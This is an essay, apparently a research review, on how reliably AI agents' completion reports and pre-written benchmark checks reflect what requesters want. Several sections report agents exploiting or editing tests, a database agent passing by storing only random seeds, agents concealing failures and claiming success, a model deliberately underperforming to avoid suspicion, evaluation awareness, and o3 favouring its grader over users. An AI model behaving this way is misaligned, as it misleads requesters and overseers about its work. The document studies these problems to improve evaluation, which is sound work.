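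Laboratory tests may also overstate how honestly a model reports in ordinary use, because the model may report more carefully when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judging model found signs that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested had shaped one of its choices, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

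### How reliable a report would have to be

The most useful figure for a requester would be the share of completion claims that are wrong or leave out something important. To measure it, someone other than the agent would have to compare a random sample of claims with both the transcript and the finished work. The sample should come from ordinary use, so that the agent can't tell it is being tested. It should also include tasks that the agent often fails, because an agent that always claimed success would look reliable on easy tasks.

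The acceptable rate of false completion claims depends on the cost of checking and the cost of a mistake. Suppose placing test orders on the page takes $5 of the bakery owner's time, and a missed fault would cost her $500. If her check always finds the fault, skipping it makes sense only when fewer than 1% of completion claims are false. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, someone would need to check about 300 claims and find them all true.

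A large provider could quickly collect 300 checked claims, but it would have an interest in the result, so an outside auditor should choose the sample. The audit would also have to continue, because providers keep replacing their models and one version's record is only weak evidence about the next. Anthropic's June card covered Fable 5, but by 9 November the company had moved on to Fable 5.2, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

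None of the published results comes close to this standard for work that matters. GPT-6 Astra's 5% rate in the robot tasks is the lowest, and at that rate the owner would lose an average of $25 each time she skipped a $5 check. The agent's report is good enough for a first sketch of the page, because she will look at the sketch anyway.

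## Does a check written in advance measure what was wanted?

If the agent's report can't settle whether a task is done, a check has to. The case for fixing success criteria in advance assumes that someone can write a good check before the work exists. Agent benchmarks are the largest test of that assumption. A benchmark is a set of tasks, each with a check that its developers write once and apply to every agent that attempts the task. Researchers have since reviewed more than a thousand of these tasks to see whether the checks' results are correct.

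Nobody is waiting for the result of a benchmark task, so "what was wanted" can only mean what the task's author or an expert would accept. A benchmark check is therefore easier to write than a check for the bakery page, which has to match one owner's taste. If specialists often get benchmark checks wrong, a shop owner writing her first list of criteria shouldn't expect to do better.

### Hidden tests, final states and rubrics

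The SWE-bench family of benchmarks tests coding agents on past changes to real software projects. Suppose a user of a program for bakery websites reports that customers can order cakes for dates in the past. A developer fixes this and adds a test that tries to order a cake for yesterday. To turn this into a benchmark task, researchers give an agent the bug report and the code as it was before the fix, but withhold the developer's fix and test. They then run the developer's test on the agent's finished code, along with older tests that show whether the rest of the program still works. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder member of the family, has 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models' pass rate on them rose from 23% to 80% in eight months.

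Another kind of check inspects only the state the agent leaves behind, not how it worked. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can operate the parts of a web page, such as date pickers and sliders. One of its 2,910 tasks shows three similar tables, for orders, invoices and payouts. The agent has to filter the invoices to show late payments in euros and click that table's Apply button. A program then reads the page's internal state. It passes the work only if the invoices table has both filters, the other two tables have none, and the agent applied its choices rather than just selecting them. Placing a test order and looking in the bakery owner's inbox is the same kind of check.

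Neither design suits a request with many good answers. For Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, the solution was to fix the standard and leave the answer open. They wrote 77 everyday requests with an average of 7.6 success criteria each. In one, the agent recommends one to three studio flats, and the check has three parts:

- A program recalculates the monthly costs and compares them with the renter's limit.
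- A model opens each property's own listing page to see whether it supports the rent and the date that the agent reported.
- A model judge gives each part of the result a score from 1 to 5, using a rubric that describes what would earn a 1, a 3 and a 5.

The work passes if it scores at least 85% overall and at least 3 on every part. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks.

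Huang and colleagues also tried to write down what people expect without saying so. Someone moving from Florida to Minnesota, for example, needs advice about cold weather even if they don't ask for it. But their benchmark measures only observable properties of the work and excludes the user's satisfaction and unexpressed preferences. A renter who didn't like the street could still reject a flat that passed every criterion.

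The same result can score differently against a fixed criterion if it is checked later. When Huang and colleagues rescored the same results after 30 days, the average fell from 69% to 61% because prices and other details on the web had changed. The later score is more useful to someone who still hopes to rent a flat, but the score from the day of delivery is a fairer measure of whether the agent did its job.

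### How to test the test

A check based on one good solution tends to reject other good solutions. If the original developer's cake form said "Please choose a later date", a test that looks for those words will fail a page that says "Too soon". In *SciHorizon-ELAB*, Qin, Qin and colleagues (2026) avoid this when they turn written laboratory protocols into tasks for simulated robots. One AI agent plans the robot's movements, and another writes the conditions for success without seeing the plan. But both agents work from the same structured reading of the protocol, so if that reading mixes up two flasks, the plan and the check will both use the wrong one.

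A check should also fail before the agent starts, since otherwise an agent could pass by doing nothing. *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates thousands of tasks in simulated services to train a model. If the requested change is already in place at the start, the system makes a new task. *Veritas* writes checks automatically and tries each one on a result known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting files. If a check accepts the wrong result, the system has the check rewritten once.

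This rule needs an exception for tasks in which the right outcome is to change nothing, such as turning down a refund that company policy forbids. A check on those tasks has to cover something else, such as what the agent told the customer. In 23 airline tasks in τ²-bench, which tests customer service agents, the official check covers only whether anything changed, so an agent that never replies gets full marks.

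Hiding the check stops an agent from building only what the check looks for. Guan and colleagues keep the target values out of the page's text and out of the labels that agents can read. But an agent can still pass a hidden check without doing the task if it can alter the place where the check runs. *Veritas* cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The official tests ran in an environment that the agent or its code could modify, and the scoring programs accepted whatever result came out.

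A hidden test is also unfair if it requires something the instructions never mention. A requester can avoid this by stating every criterion and hiding only the test cases. The bakery owner would tell the agent that the page must refuse pickup times less than 48 hours away, but not that she will test it across the weekend when the clocks change.

The most useful safeguard is probably to try the check on work whose quality is already known. Guan and colleagues had a person complete every task twice by hand, which exposed tasks that were broken or no longer matched their descriptions. At least three people worked on each EverydayBench task, and they revised its criteria until valid alternatives in trial runs passed and known failures lost marks.

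*Veritas* audits τ²-bench with such samples, produced mechanically from a correct solution. Removing a step or changing one value made a near miss, and adding a step that only reads data made a harmless variation. The official check sorted all the samples correctly on 89 of 146 tasks. On another 33, it caught only about half of the near misses. It never rejected a harmless variation.

The bakery owner can do this without programming. She could ask the agent for a second version of the page that sends orders to the wrong address, then see whether that version fails her test.

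### How accurate are checks written by AI?

Most requesters will not write test programs themselves, so the agent's provider or another AI system will probably do it for them. *Veritas* tested how well this works by giving a coding agent each task's description and starting files, but no solution, and having it write a check. The researchers ran the check on attempts they had prepared, such as a reference solution, an empty attempt and a damaged copy of the solution. They treated the benchmark's official verdicts as the right answers, after removing tasks and attempts on which those verdicts were demonstrably unreliable.

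They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of attempts on which the two verdicts match, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would match by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If half the attempts are good and the check passes half of them, a kappa of 0.79 means the verdicts match on 89% of attempts, and a kappa of 0.47 means they match on 73%. A check that fails to produce a verdict counts as wrong.

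| Benchmark | Work | Tasks | *Veritas* | Best of seven other coding tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 58 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 138 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| TB-Science | Scientific computing | 39 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 33 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

All of these tools ran on the same model, GLM-5.2. The researchers designed their system using the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks in the table, and added the other two benchmarks only after the design was final. The scores on those two, which are lower, are therefore the better guide to how the system would do on a new kind of task.

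On Terminal-Bench, the generated checks passed only 45% of the reference solutions, along with 11% of the damaged solutions and 3% of the empty attempts. Suppose the bakery example's 100 pages, 60 of them good, went through a check that passes 45% of good pages and 11% of bad ones. It would accept 27 good pages and about 4 bad ones, and reject the other 33 good pages. A requester could be fairly confident in an accepted page but would learn little from a rejection.

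Some of these errors occur because the writer of the check didn't know a relevant fact. In one τ²-bench task, a customer books a basic economy flight and asks for her full free baggage allowance. Claude Code wrote a check without seeing the airline's policy, assumed that the fare included no bags, and rejected a correct booking that included one bag. When it could consult the *Veritas* collection of industry rules, it found that the allowance depends on membership and accepted the booking.

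The writer of a check can sometimes avoid guessing by creating a case with a known answer. In one scientific task, the agent must write a program that locates damage in a plate from ultrasonic signals passing between twelve sensors. The starting files include a placeholder that always returns the centre of the plate. The coding tool OpenCode wrote a check that required only a valid point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. The *Veritas* check altered the signals to imitate damage at three points away from the centre and required an answer within 3 cm of each. The placeholder failed, and the reference solution found all three.

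### Faults in the official checks

Checks written or reviewed by people have serious faults too. *Veritas* reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks before SWE-bench Verified came out in 2024. They flagged 61% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and the screening removed 68% of the tasks. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from the rest, and a year later researchers found that 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong code.

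OpenAI later found enough problems with SWE-bench Verified to recommend SWE-Bench Pro instead, and in July 2026 it published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter picked out 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers checked each of the 286 and found 249 broken tasks, or 34% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has retracted its recommendation.

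The faults fall into four main kinds. The bakery examples are invented.

| Fault | Bakery example | Usual result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overly strict test | The test looks for a button labelled "Order now", though the request named no label | False rejection |
| Underspecified instructions | The test requires a telephone field that nobody asked for | False rejection |
| Low-coverage test | The test submits an order but never looks for the email | False acceptance |
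| Misleading instructions | The request says two days' notice, but the test requires three | False rejection |

The engineers and the AI-assisted review disagreed most about low-coverage tests. Engineers made this their most common label on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review. The audit reviewed in depth only the tasks that the filter had picked out, so the 30% figure excludes any faults the filter missed.

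The best models had reached 80% on this benchmark. If only about 70% of its tasks are sound, they must have passed some of the broken ones. Those with low-coverage tests would be easy to pass. On the others, a model might have guessed the unstated detail or remembered the project's real code from its training. So a requester can't conclude that her test is sound just because a good agent passes it.

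The *Veritas* researchers also audited six benchmarks' official checks. They counted a fault only after running an attempt that exposed it.

| Benchmark | Official check | Tasks audited | Confirmed faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' Last Exam | A program for each task | 82 | 27 accept wrong work or reject correct work |
| τ²-bench | Final database state and expected actions | 146 | 33 accept a near miss, and 24 more can't tell an idle agent from a correct one by the database |
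| DeepSWE | Hand-written tests | 106 | 36 give full marks to a solution with a section missing |
| MCP-Atlas | One model judge for every task | 500 | 72 get different verdicts on identical input, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tests on the final state | 66 | 6 accept a defective result |
| TB-Science | Tests on the final state | 70 | 3 accept a defective result |

In one Agents' Last Exam task, the check compares five totals but doesn't test which customer each transaction is assigned to. An agent that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks. The totals were presumably easy to compute, and whoever wrote the check may never have imagined an answer that got them right without identifying any customers.

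This table counts a task if even one constructed attempt fools its check, so the figures don't measure how often real agents get a wrong verdict. Most agents would never submit a transaction list without customers. The Terminal-Bench figure is a minimum, because half of its tasks did not run properly in the researchers' set-up.

### Code that passes the tests and code that people accept

Tests can be accurate and still cover only part of what people want. A study published in March 2026 examined this with four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project. They worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three Python projects that supply 95 of the 500 tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each of 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They didn't know whether a person or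 a model had written each change.

Maintainers also reject good human work, so the researchers had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of them, so the researchers divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns 34%, for example, into 50%. On average, acceptance was 35 percentage points below the automatic score before this adjustment and 24 points below after it.

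Some rejected changes didn't fix the reported problem or broke something else. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, problems the tests didn't measure. Newer models did better on style, and most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. The tests rarely rejected valid work. When the maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, they found only one task where this had happened.

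The 24 points are a rough estimate. The calculation treats the 68% acceptance rate for human changes as exact, but with 47 changes the true rate could be between about 54% and 80%. The agents also had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after reading the maintainer's comments. The models came out between 2024 and autumn 2025, so the difference could now be much smaller, or larger if newer models have improved more at passing tests than at writing code people want.

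Epoch AI, a research group, has compared benchmark scores with people's judgements of newer models. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie. People graded these two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

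In the October study *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), people gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra the same score, 65%. The index had separated them a month earlier, with GPT-6 Astra sharing first place and Fable 5.1 behind it (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The October study had only 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Complete success instead of complete failure on one task would raise a model's average by 9 points, so small differences mean little.

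These results are weaker evidence against checks written in advance than they appear, because Epoch's graders also used a rubric and their tasks differed from those in the benchmarks. The 17 points therefore combine the effect of the check with the effect of the different tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores overstate practical usefulness, including that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade and that companies sometimes train their models for them. A bakery owner who lists only criteria that a script can test is also selecting for what is easy to grade.

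### The database that did not store its values

The database described earlier, which passed its tests without storing what its users gave it, came from Jitskit, a system that Liu, Krentsel and colleagues built to create databases for particular uses (*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, 2026). Jitskit's AI agents design a database, write the code, test it and revise it over many rounds. In this case, they made no progress for about 12 rounds, and then the database's speed suddenly jumped. Surprised by the jump, a human reviewer read the code and found a random number generator where the code should have looked up stored values.

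The benchmark computed each test value from a 16-byte seed and the value's key, which is the name the database stores it under. The agent's database therefore kept only the seeds.

This made the program faster because the data fitted in memory. An example specification in the paper has 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 GB, and a memory limit of 8 GB. The seeds for that many values take only 4 GB.

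Liu and colleagues recommend test values that nobody can recompute, with fresh randomness in every run. They also suggest restarting the database or restricting its memory during the test, so that it has to store what it receives.

In another run, the agent used each key directly as the position of its value. This worked because the test's keys were whole numbers with hardly any gaps. With ordinary keys, such as email addresses, two customers could end up in the same place and the database would return wrong answers without warning. But if a company's keys really are consecutive numbers, it can say so in the specification, and the shortcut is then a sensible way to save time rather than cheating.

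A third problem came from an unstated assumption rather than a shortcut. The specification allowed 8 GB of memory, and the agent's database used all of it before receiving any requests. It crashed within 30 seconds. The researchers had assumed that any reasonable design would leave some memory free, so they added a line about spare memory, and the next version left about 15% free.

Jitskit now has an AI auditor that reads the code every few rounds, looks for shortcuts and adds tests. Jitskit's databases were faster than the best existing product on all 18 specifications the researchers tried. So the researchers got good results from automatic checks, but only by adding to the checks during the work.

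### Bad checks, missing criteria and inconsistent judges

When a check passes work that a requester rejects, there are three likely causes. The check may be bad, so it passes work that breaks a criterion the requester wrote down. A criterion may be missing, so the work satisfies the whole list and still isn't what she wanted. Or she may be inconsistent, and would have accepted the same work on another day. The first problem needs a better test, the second a longer list, and the third more judges.

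Krentsel and colleagues make similar distinctions for software. They say a check has an evaluation gap when it passes work that violates a written requirement, and developers can in principle close that gap. The requirement gap is harder to close, as is the model gap, which is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and those in real use. They attribute the database failure to both a requirement gap, because nobody had written that the database must store arbitrary values, and a model gap, because the test values were unrealistically predictable.

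That classification is debatable. The example specification for Jitskit requires a read to return the last value written. A database that keeps only seeds breaks this rule as soon as someone stores a value that doesn't come from the benchmark's formula. On that reading, the written requirement was adequate, and the fault was in testing it only with predictable values. Random values would still be the remedy, but anyone counting causes would classify the case differently.

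Even a perfect check can't make up for the wrong criterion. Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes a comparison between the written version of an OpenAI proof about fluid flow and its Lean version. In one place, the Lean version started from a stronger assumption, so it proved a weaker result than the written argument intended. The researchers did not conclude that the written proof was wrong. Only a person who knew the intended statement could notice that Lean had checked a slightly different one.

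The audits mostly identify faulty checks. OpenAI's reviewers worked from the instructions, the tests and a reference solution, so they could find contradictions among these but not something the requester wanted that all three left out. Underspecified instructions are a partial exception, because the tests included a criterion that the request omitted. An agent faces the same problem when a requester doesn't tell it part of the standard she will use to judge its work.

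The maintainers' study includes all three causes. Some changes pass without fixing the bug, which points to a bad check, and some work but break the project's conventions, which points to a missing criterion. Dividing by the 68% rate reduced the difference from 35 points to 24, so the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency may account for about 11 points. But only one maintainer reviewed each change, and standards may have changed since the projects accepted the human-written ones, so some of those 11 points could reflect a firm new standard instead of an inconsistent reviewer.

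People can also disagree when they have the same criteria and evidence. Huang and colleagues had two people score 72 parts of EverydayBench results using the rubrics and the findings of the automatic checks. The two scorers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.64, and the model judge agreed with them at 0.63. These figures measure how consistently people and models apply the rubric, but not whether the rubric describes what a user would want.

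One study could estimate how much each cause contributes. Researchers would collect several hundred results from real requesters who had written their criteria in advance. Each requester would judge the result without seeing the check's verdict, and judge it again a few weeks later. Two experts would separately decide whether it met the written list. Suppose the check accepted 200 results and the requesters at first rejected 80 of them:

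| What the researchers find | Results | Cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The experts agree that the result breaks a written criterion | 30 | Bad check |
| The result meets the list, and the requester rejects it both times | 35 | Missing criterion |
| The result meets the list, and the requester accepts it the second time | 15 | Inconsistent judge |

These numbers are invented, and some cases would be hard to sort, such as a result the experts disagree on. To test the sorting, the researchers could repair the bad checks and count how many of the 30 results now fail, then add the missing criteria to the instructions and have agents redo those tasks.

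A requester who rejects a result twice may still have formed her objection only when she saw it. To find out how often this happens, the researchers could show half of the requesters a rough example before they list their criteria. If those requesters rejected far fewer results over criteria missing from their lists, it would be worth showing every requester an example first. If the example made no difference, the requesters probably knew the missing criteria but forgot to write them down, or a single example wasn't enough to reveal them.

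## Changing the criteria after work has begun

An owner who rejects work that meets every agreed criterion has changed the criteria, even if she has a good reason. An agent changes them when it edits a test or does a smaller job than the one it accepted. The change is an amendment if both sides know about it and somebody records it. Otherwise, they can end up arguing about what the criteria were as well as whether the work met them.

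### Why requesters change their minds

Suppose the bakery page has been taking orders for a week, and the owner now objects that it has no daily order limit. She could make the same complaint for different reasons. She may have learned from experience, since she had never taken orders online and only saw the problem on a busy Saturday. She may be judging with hindsight, blaming the agent for missing a limit that seems obvious now but that she missed too. Or she may want her money back, and the missing limit is the first fault she found.

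Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, tested hindsight with a hard anagram task. Participants predicted their own performance either before or after the task. The "predictions" made afterwards were closer to actual performance. Participants who had committed to a prediction beforehand revised their opinion of their own verbal ability more. A requester who tries to recall what she expected will probably remember something too close to what happened. This won't necessarily make her harsher, because she may recall wanting roughly the page she got, accept it, and never notice that her list of criteria was poor.

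In 2005, Uhlmann and Cohen published experiments on people who adjust their criteria to reach the verdict they prefer. Participants assessed a male or female applicant, either streetwise or well educated, for a job such as police chief. They treated whichever quality the man had as more important for the job, though they did not rate the men's qualities more highly. In another experiment, participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's gender, and the preference for men disappeared.

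The 2005 results now look weak. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, combined one of the experiments with a later one and ran the combined version on a larger sample. Male participants slightly preferred the women, by 0.13 standard deviations, and female participants had almost no preference. The applicant's gender had no overall effect on the criteria. Participants who considered themselves especially objective did shift the criteria, but in favour of women. The team did not repeat the experiment on commitment, so that finding still rests on the original small study.

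Ebersole's last study is better evidence that committing early helps. Participants who had or expected to have children read about research comparing day care with care at home. The research used two methods, which pointed to different conclusions. Some participants had to say which method they trusted more before they saw any results. Their beliefs were not linked to how they judged the methods, whereas the other participants found fault with the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs.

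Tierney and colleagues reanalysed the data to separate beliefs from wishes. They looked at people who thought home care was better but used day care or planned to, and so had reason to hope that day care was just as good. These people judged the research by their beliefs rather than their hopes, which reversed the result of an earlier, smaller study and meant there was no wishful thinking for commitment to remove. For the bakery, this suggests that writing the list first would help an owner who expects pages built by AI to be bad. It is still unclear whether it would restrain an owner who wants a refund.

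### Outcomes switched in clinical trials

Medical researchers have more at stake than participants in a laboratory, and their original criteria are often on public record. Before a clinical trial begins, many countries require researchers to register the outcomes they will measure. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked how well researchers keep to those outcomes. For all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, they compared the report with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial.

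Researchers correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary outcomes they had planned and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new, an average of 5.4 per trial, and declared only 13.7% of all the outcomes they added. Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one discrepancy.

A switched outcome doesn't prove bad intent. In an earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite, switching favoured statistically significant results in half the trials that researchers had checked for this pattern. The reviewers thought the true share was probably higher, but some switches may have had other explanations.

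Switching matters even when the motive is innocent. If a treatment does nothing, a single outcome has a 5% chance of passing the usual test for a real effect. A researcher who can choose among 12 independent outcomes afterwards, about the average number of planned secondary outcomes in these trials, has a much better chance of finding one that passes:

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

The bakery owner has the same freedom if she can pick her standard after seeing the page. Suppose there are 12 things she might have asked for, and a good page has an independent 5% chance of lacking each one. She can then find grounds to reject a good page 46% of the time.

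Recording the original criteria did not correct the reports. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Two of the five journals rejected every letter, and one of them replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. Likewise, a dated list of criteria in the owner's inbox is useful only if somebody compares the finished page with it.

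Scientists do something similar with their hypotheses. Kerr's *HARKing* (1998) defines the term, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", as presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if it had come before them. His survey data suggested that scientists often do this and widely disapprove of it. By this definition, forming a hypothesis after seeing the results is fine as long as scientists don't present it as one they had beforehand.

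A later critique, *The Costs of HARKing*, disputes that the practice has done the harm Kerr feared, partly because reviewers and readers can often examine the research materials and data themselves. The same reasoning applies to some complaints about an agent's work. If the page shows one customer's telephone number to another, anyone can see the fault, so it hardly matters whether the owner thought of that requirement before or after work began. But if she objects to the colours, the provider has only her word that she would have objected to them from the start.

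### How preregistration handles honest change

Before collecting data, many scientists now preregister their studies by writing down their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis and filing a dated copy in an archive. They can still depart from a bad plan. Willroth and Atherton (2024), in *Best Laid Plans*, observe that researchers rarely follow their plans perfectly and often have legitimate reasons not to. A plan keeps much of its value if researchers document and report each deviation, though most psychologists who deviate either don't report it or do so unsystematically.

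According to *Update your preregistration*, guidance for users of the archive PsychArchives, researchers who have not yet had access to their data can submit a new version of their preregistration with a new date and a short description of the changes. The old version stays on record. Once researchers have had access to the data, they list any further changes in a report that accompanies the finished paper.

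Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes at the end of their own project and declared both. When they assessed the trials, they counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers had openly declared the change, whatever reason they gave.

In *When and how to deviate from a preregistration*, Lakens (2024) asks researchers not only to disclose a deviation but also to consider how it affects the validity of their conclusion and the severity of their test, which is roughly how likely the test was to expose a false claim. The same considerations apply to changes in the bakery's checks. If the test order goes to a misspelt email address, correcting the address makes the check more valid without making it easier to pass. Dropping the inbox check because the emails are slow leaves a less informative test that is easier to pass.

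Most of this suits an agent's work well, but a success criterion differs from a hypothesis. Rewriting a hypothesis after seeing the data doesn't make it any truer, whereas a criterion describes what the requester wants, and that can change. As the research on criteria drift found, people often discover what they want by seeing a draft, so a ban on changes after seeing results would rule out the most useful ones. But if the page met the requester's Monday list on Tuesday, a change she makes on Wednesday is a request for more work and doesn't mean the page failed the original criteria.

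A scientist who deviates from a plan mainly needs to warn readers, but a requester who changes the criteria may make the agent redo finished work at the provider's expense. The provider therefore needs a chance to agree or object, as well as notice of the change. Contract law has its own rules for such modifications.

### When the agent changes the standard

An agent can get its work judged more favorably without improving it. It might change the minimum notice in the bakery's test from 48 hours to 24. It might leave the test alone and build a page that refuses only the pickup times used in the test. Or it might skip the email step and report that the order form is finished.

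*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents exploit tests. The researchers took existing coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if a correct program returned 2, the changed test might require 3. Agents could read and edit the tests, but their instructions were to leave them unchanged and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. No program that followed the instructions could pass, so every pass meant the agent had exploited the tests. For the larger tasks, the researchers tried the original solution and an empty one, and removed any altered test that either could pass.

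GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76% of the larger tasks when one expected value was wrong and 54% when the tests also contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short, single-file problems with one wrong value. Claude models mostly edited the tests, despite the instruction, while OpenAI's models used a wider mix of exploits.

AI companies have since released much stronger models, so these rates are out of date, but the changes that lowered them may still be useful. The table shows how often GPT-5 exploited contradictory tests.

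| Change | Tasks | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter instructions to stop and report a faulty test | Short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions to stop and report a faulty test | Larger projects | 66% | 54% |
| A way to hand the task back to a person | Larger projects | 54% | 9% |

GPT-5 and o3 exploited more than 85% of the short problems even when the instructions told them only to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. Ambiguity in the looser instructions therefore probably doesn't fully explain why the agents treated passing the tests as the job. However, the agents received feedback about failed tests and could submit up to ten times, which may have suggested that passing was what counted.

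The option to hand the task back worked nearly as well for o3, whose rate of exploiting the tests fell from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It gives an agent an alternative to failing or exploiting the test, and using it is in effect a request to amend the criteria. Requesters will need to offer this option in ordinary work too, since OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found tasks whose instructions and tests unintentionally contradicted each other.

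Other precautions had drawbacks. Hiding the tests reduced exploitation to almost nothing, but agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped agents from editing them, but it did not stop agents from exploiting the tests in other ways. Allowing several submissions raised the average success rate on possible tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the exploitation rate from 33% to 38%. AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the exploits on short problems but only 42% to 65% on larger projects.

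Reports from 2026 suggest that stronger models still do this, but don't show whether it has become rarer since 2025. Smyth and colleagues cite the evaluation organisation METR, which reported more cheating on its hardest agent tasks. They also cite research in which agents faced broken tools or missing files, concealed the problem and reported success. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes a model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

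Agents in OverclaimBench often narrowed the task without saying so. This is harder to catch because every test the agent runs can still pass. An agent that skips the bakery's email step may have a good reason, such as having no access to the owner's mail account. If it tells her, she can accept the smaller job or give it access.

### Models that side with the grader

Training may explain some of this behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader usually rewards what the developers want, so a model whose goal is to complete the task usually behaves the same as one whose goal is a high score.

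In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model follows its grader by giving copies of the model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewarded. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences were swapped. The more the two copies differed in behaviour, the more the model was following the grader. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a model may recognise the test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example and sided with the user.

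The researchers applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one coding task, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest and could complete the work only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
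| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The differences are more informative than the individual rates because all the documents discussed honesty, which alone probably made the model more honest. A broader test used 14 sets of coding tasks and harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers, though the trend was stronger on some sets than others. Its choices between the other parties changed comparatively little.

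In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number, but the accompanying data showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model ignored the user's request in order to satisfy the grader. In tests designed to elicit this behaviour, two stages of o3 acted to satisfy the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts.

Flawed tests in training could make the problem worse. The researchers also examined a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

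The o3 stages had no safety training, so these figures don't show how often a released product would do this. Still, they give requesters reason to be careful about relying on a stated purpose. The bakery owner might write "customers must give enough notice for me to bake" beside her 48-hour test, but an agent that expects to be judged only by the test may still build only what passes it. She should also vary the pickup times she tests and tell the agent that reporting a contradiction is an acceptable way to end the job.

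### An amendment to the bakery page

Suppose the agent started on Monday 8 June. On Wednesday the owner tries a draft and finds that customers can enter any pickup time, including 3 a.m. She asks for a list of pickup times instead. The record of the amendment might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Old wording | The form rejects an order with no pickup time, or with a pickup time less than 48 hours away. |
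| New wording | The form offers half-hourly pickup times from 8:00 to 17:00, Tuesday to Saturday. It rejects any other time, and any time less than 48 hours away. |
| Date | Wednesday 10 June, 14:20 |
| Reason | The draft accepted an order for three in the morning, when the shop is shut. |
| Approval | The owner approved the wording. The provider approved the extra work and a new deadline, Monday instead of Friday. |
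| Work already done | The form passed its old check on Tuesday, and that result stands. The agent replaces the time field and repeats the checks on the form, the notice rule and the email. The design and photographs stay as they are. |

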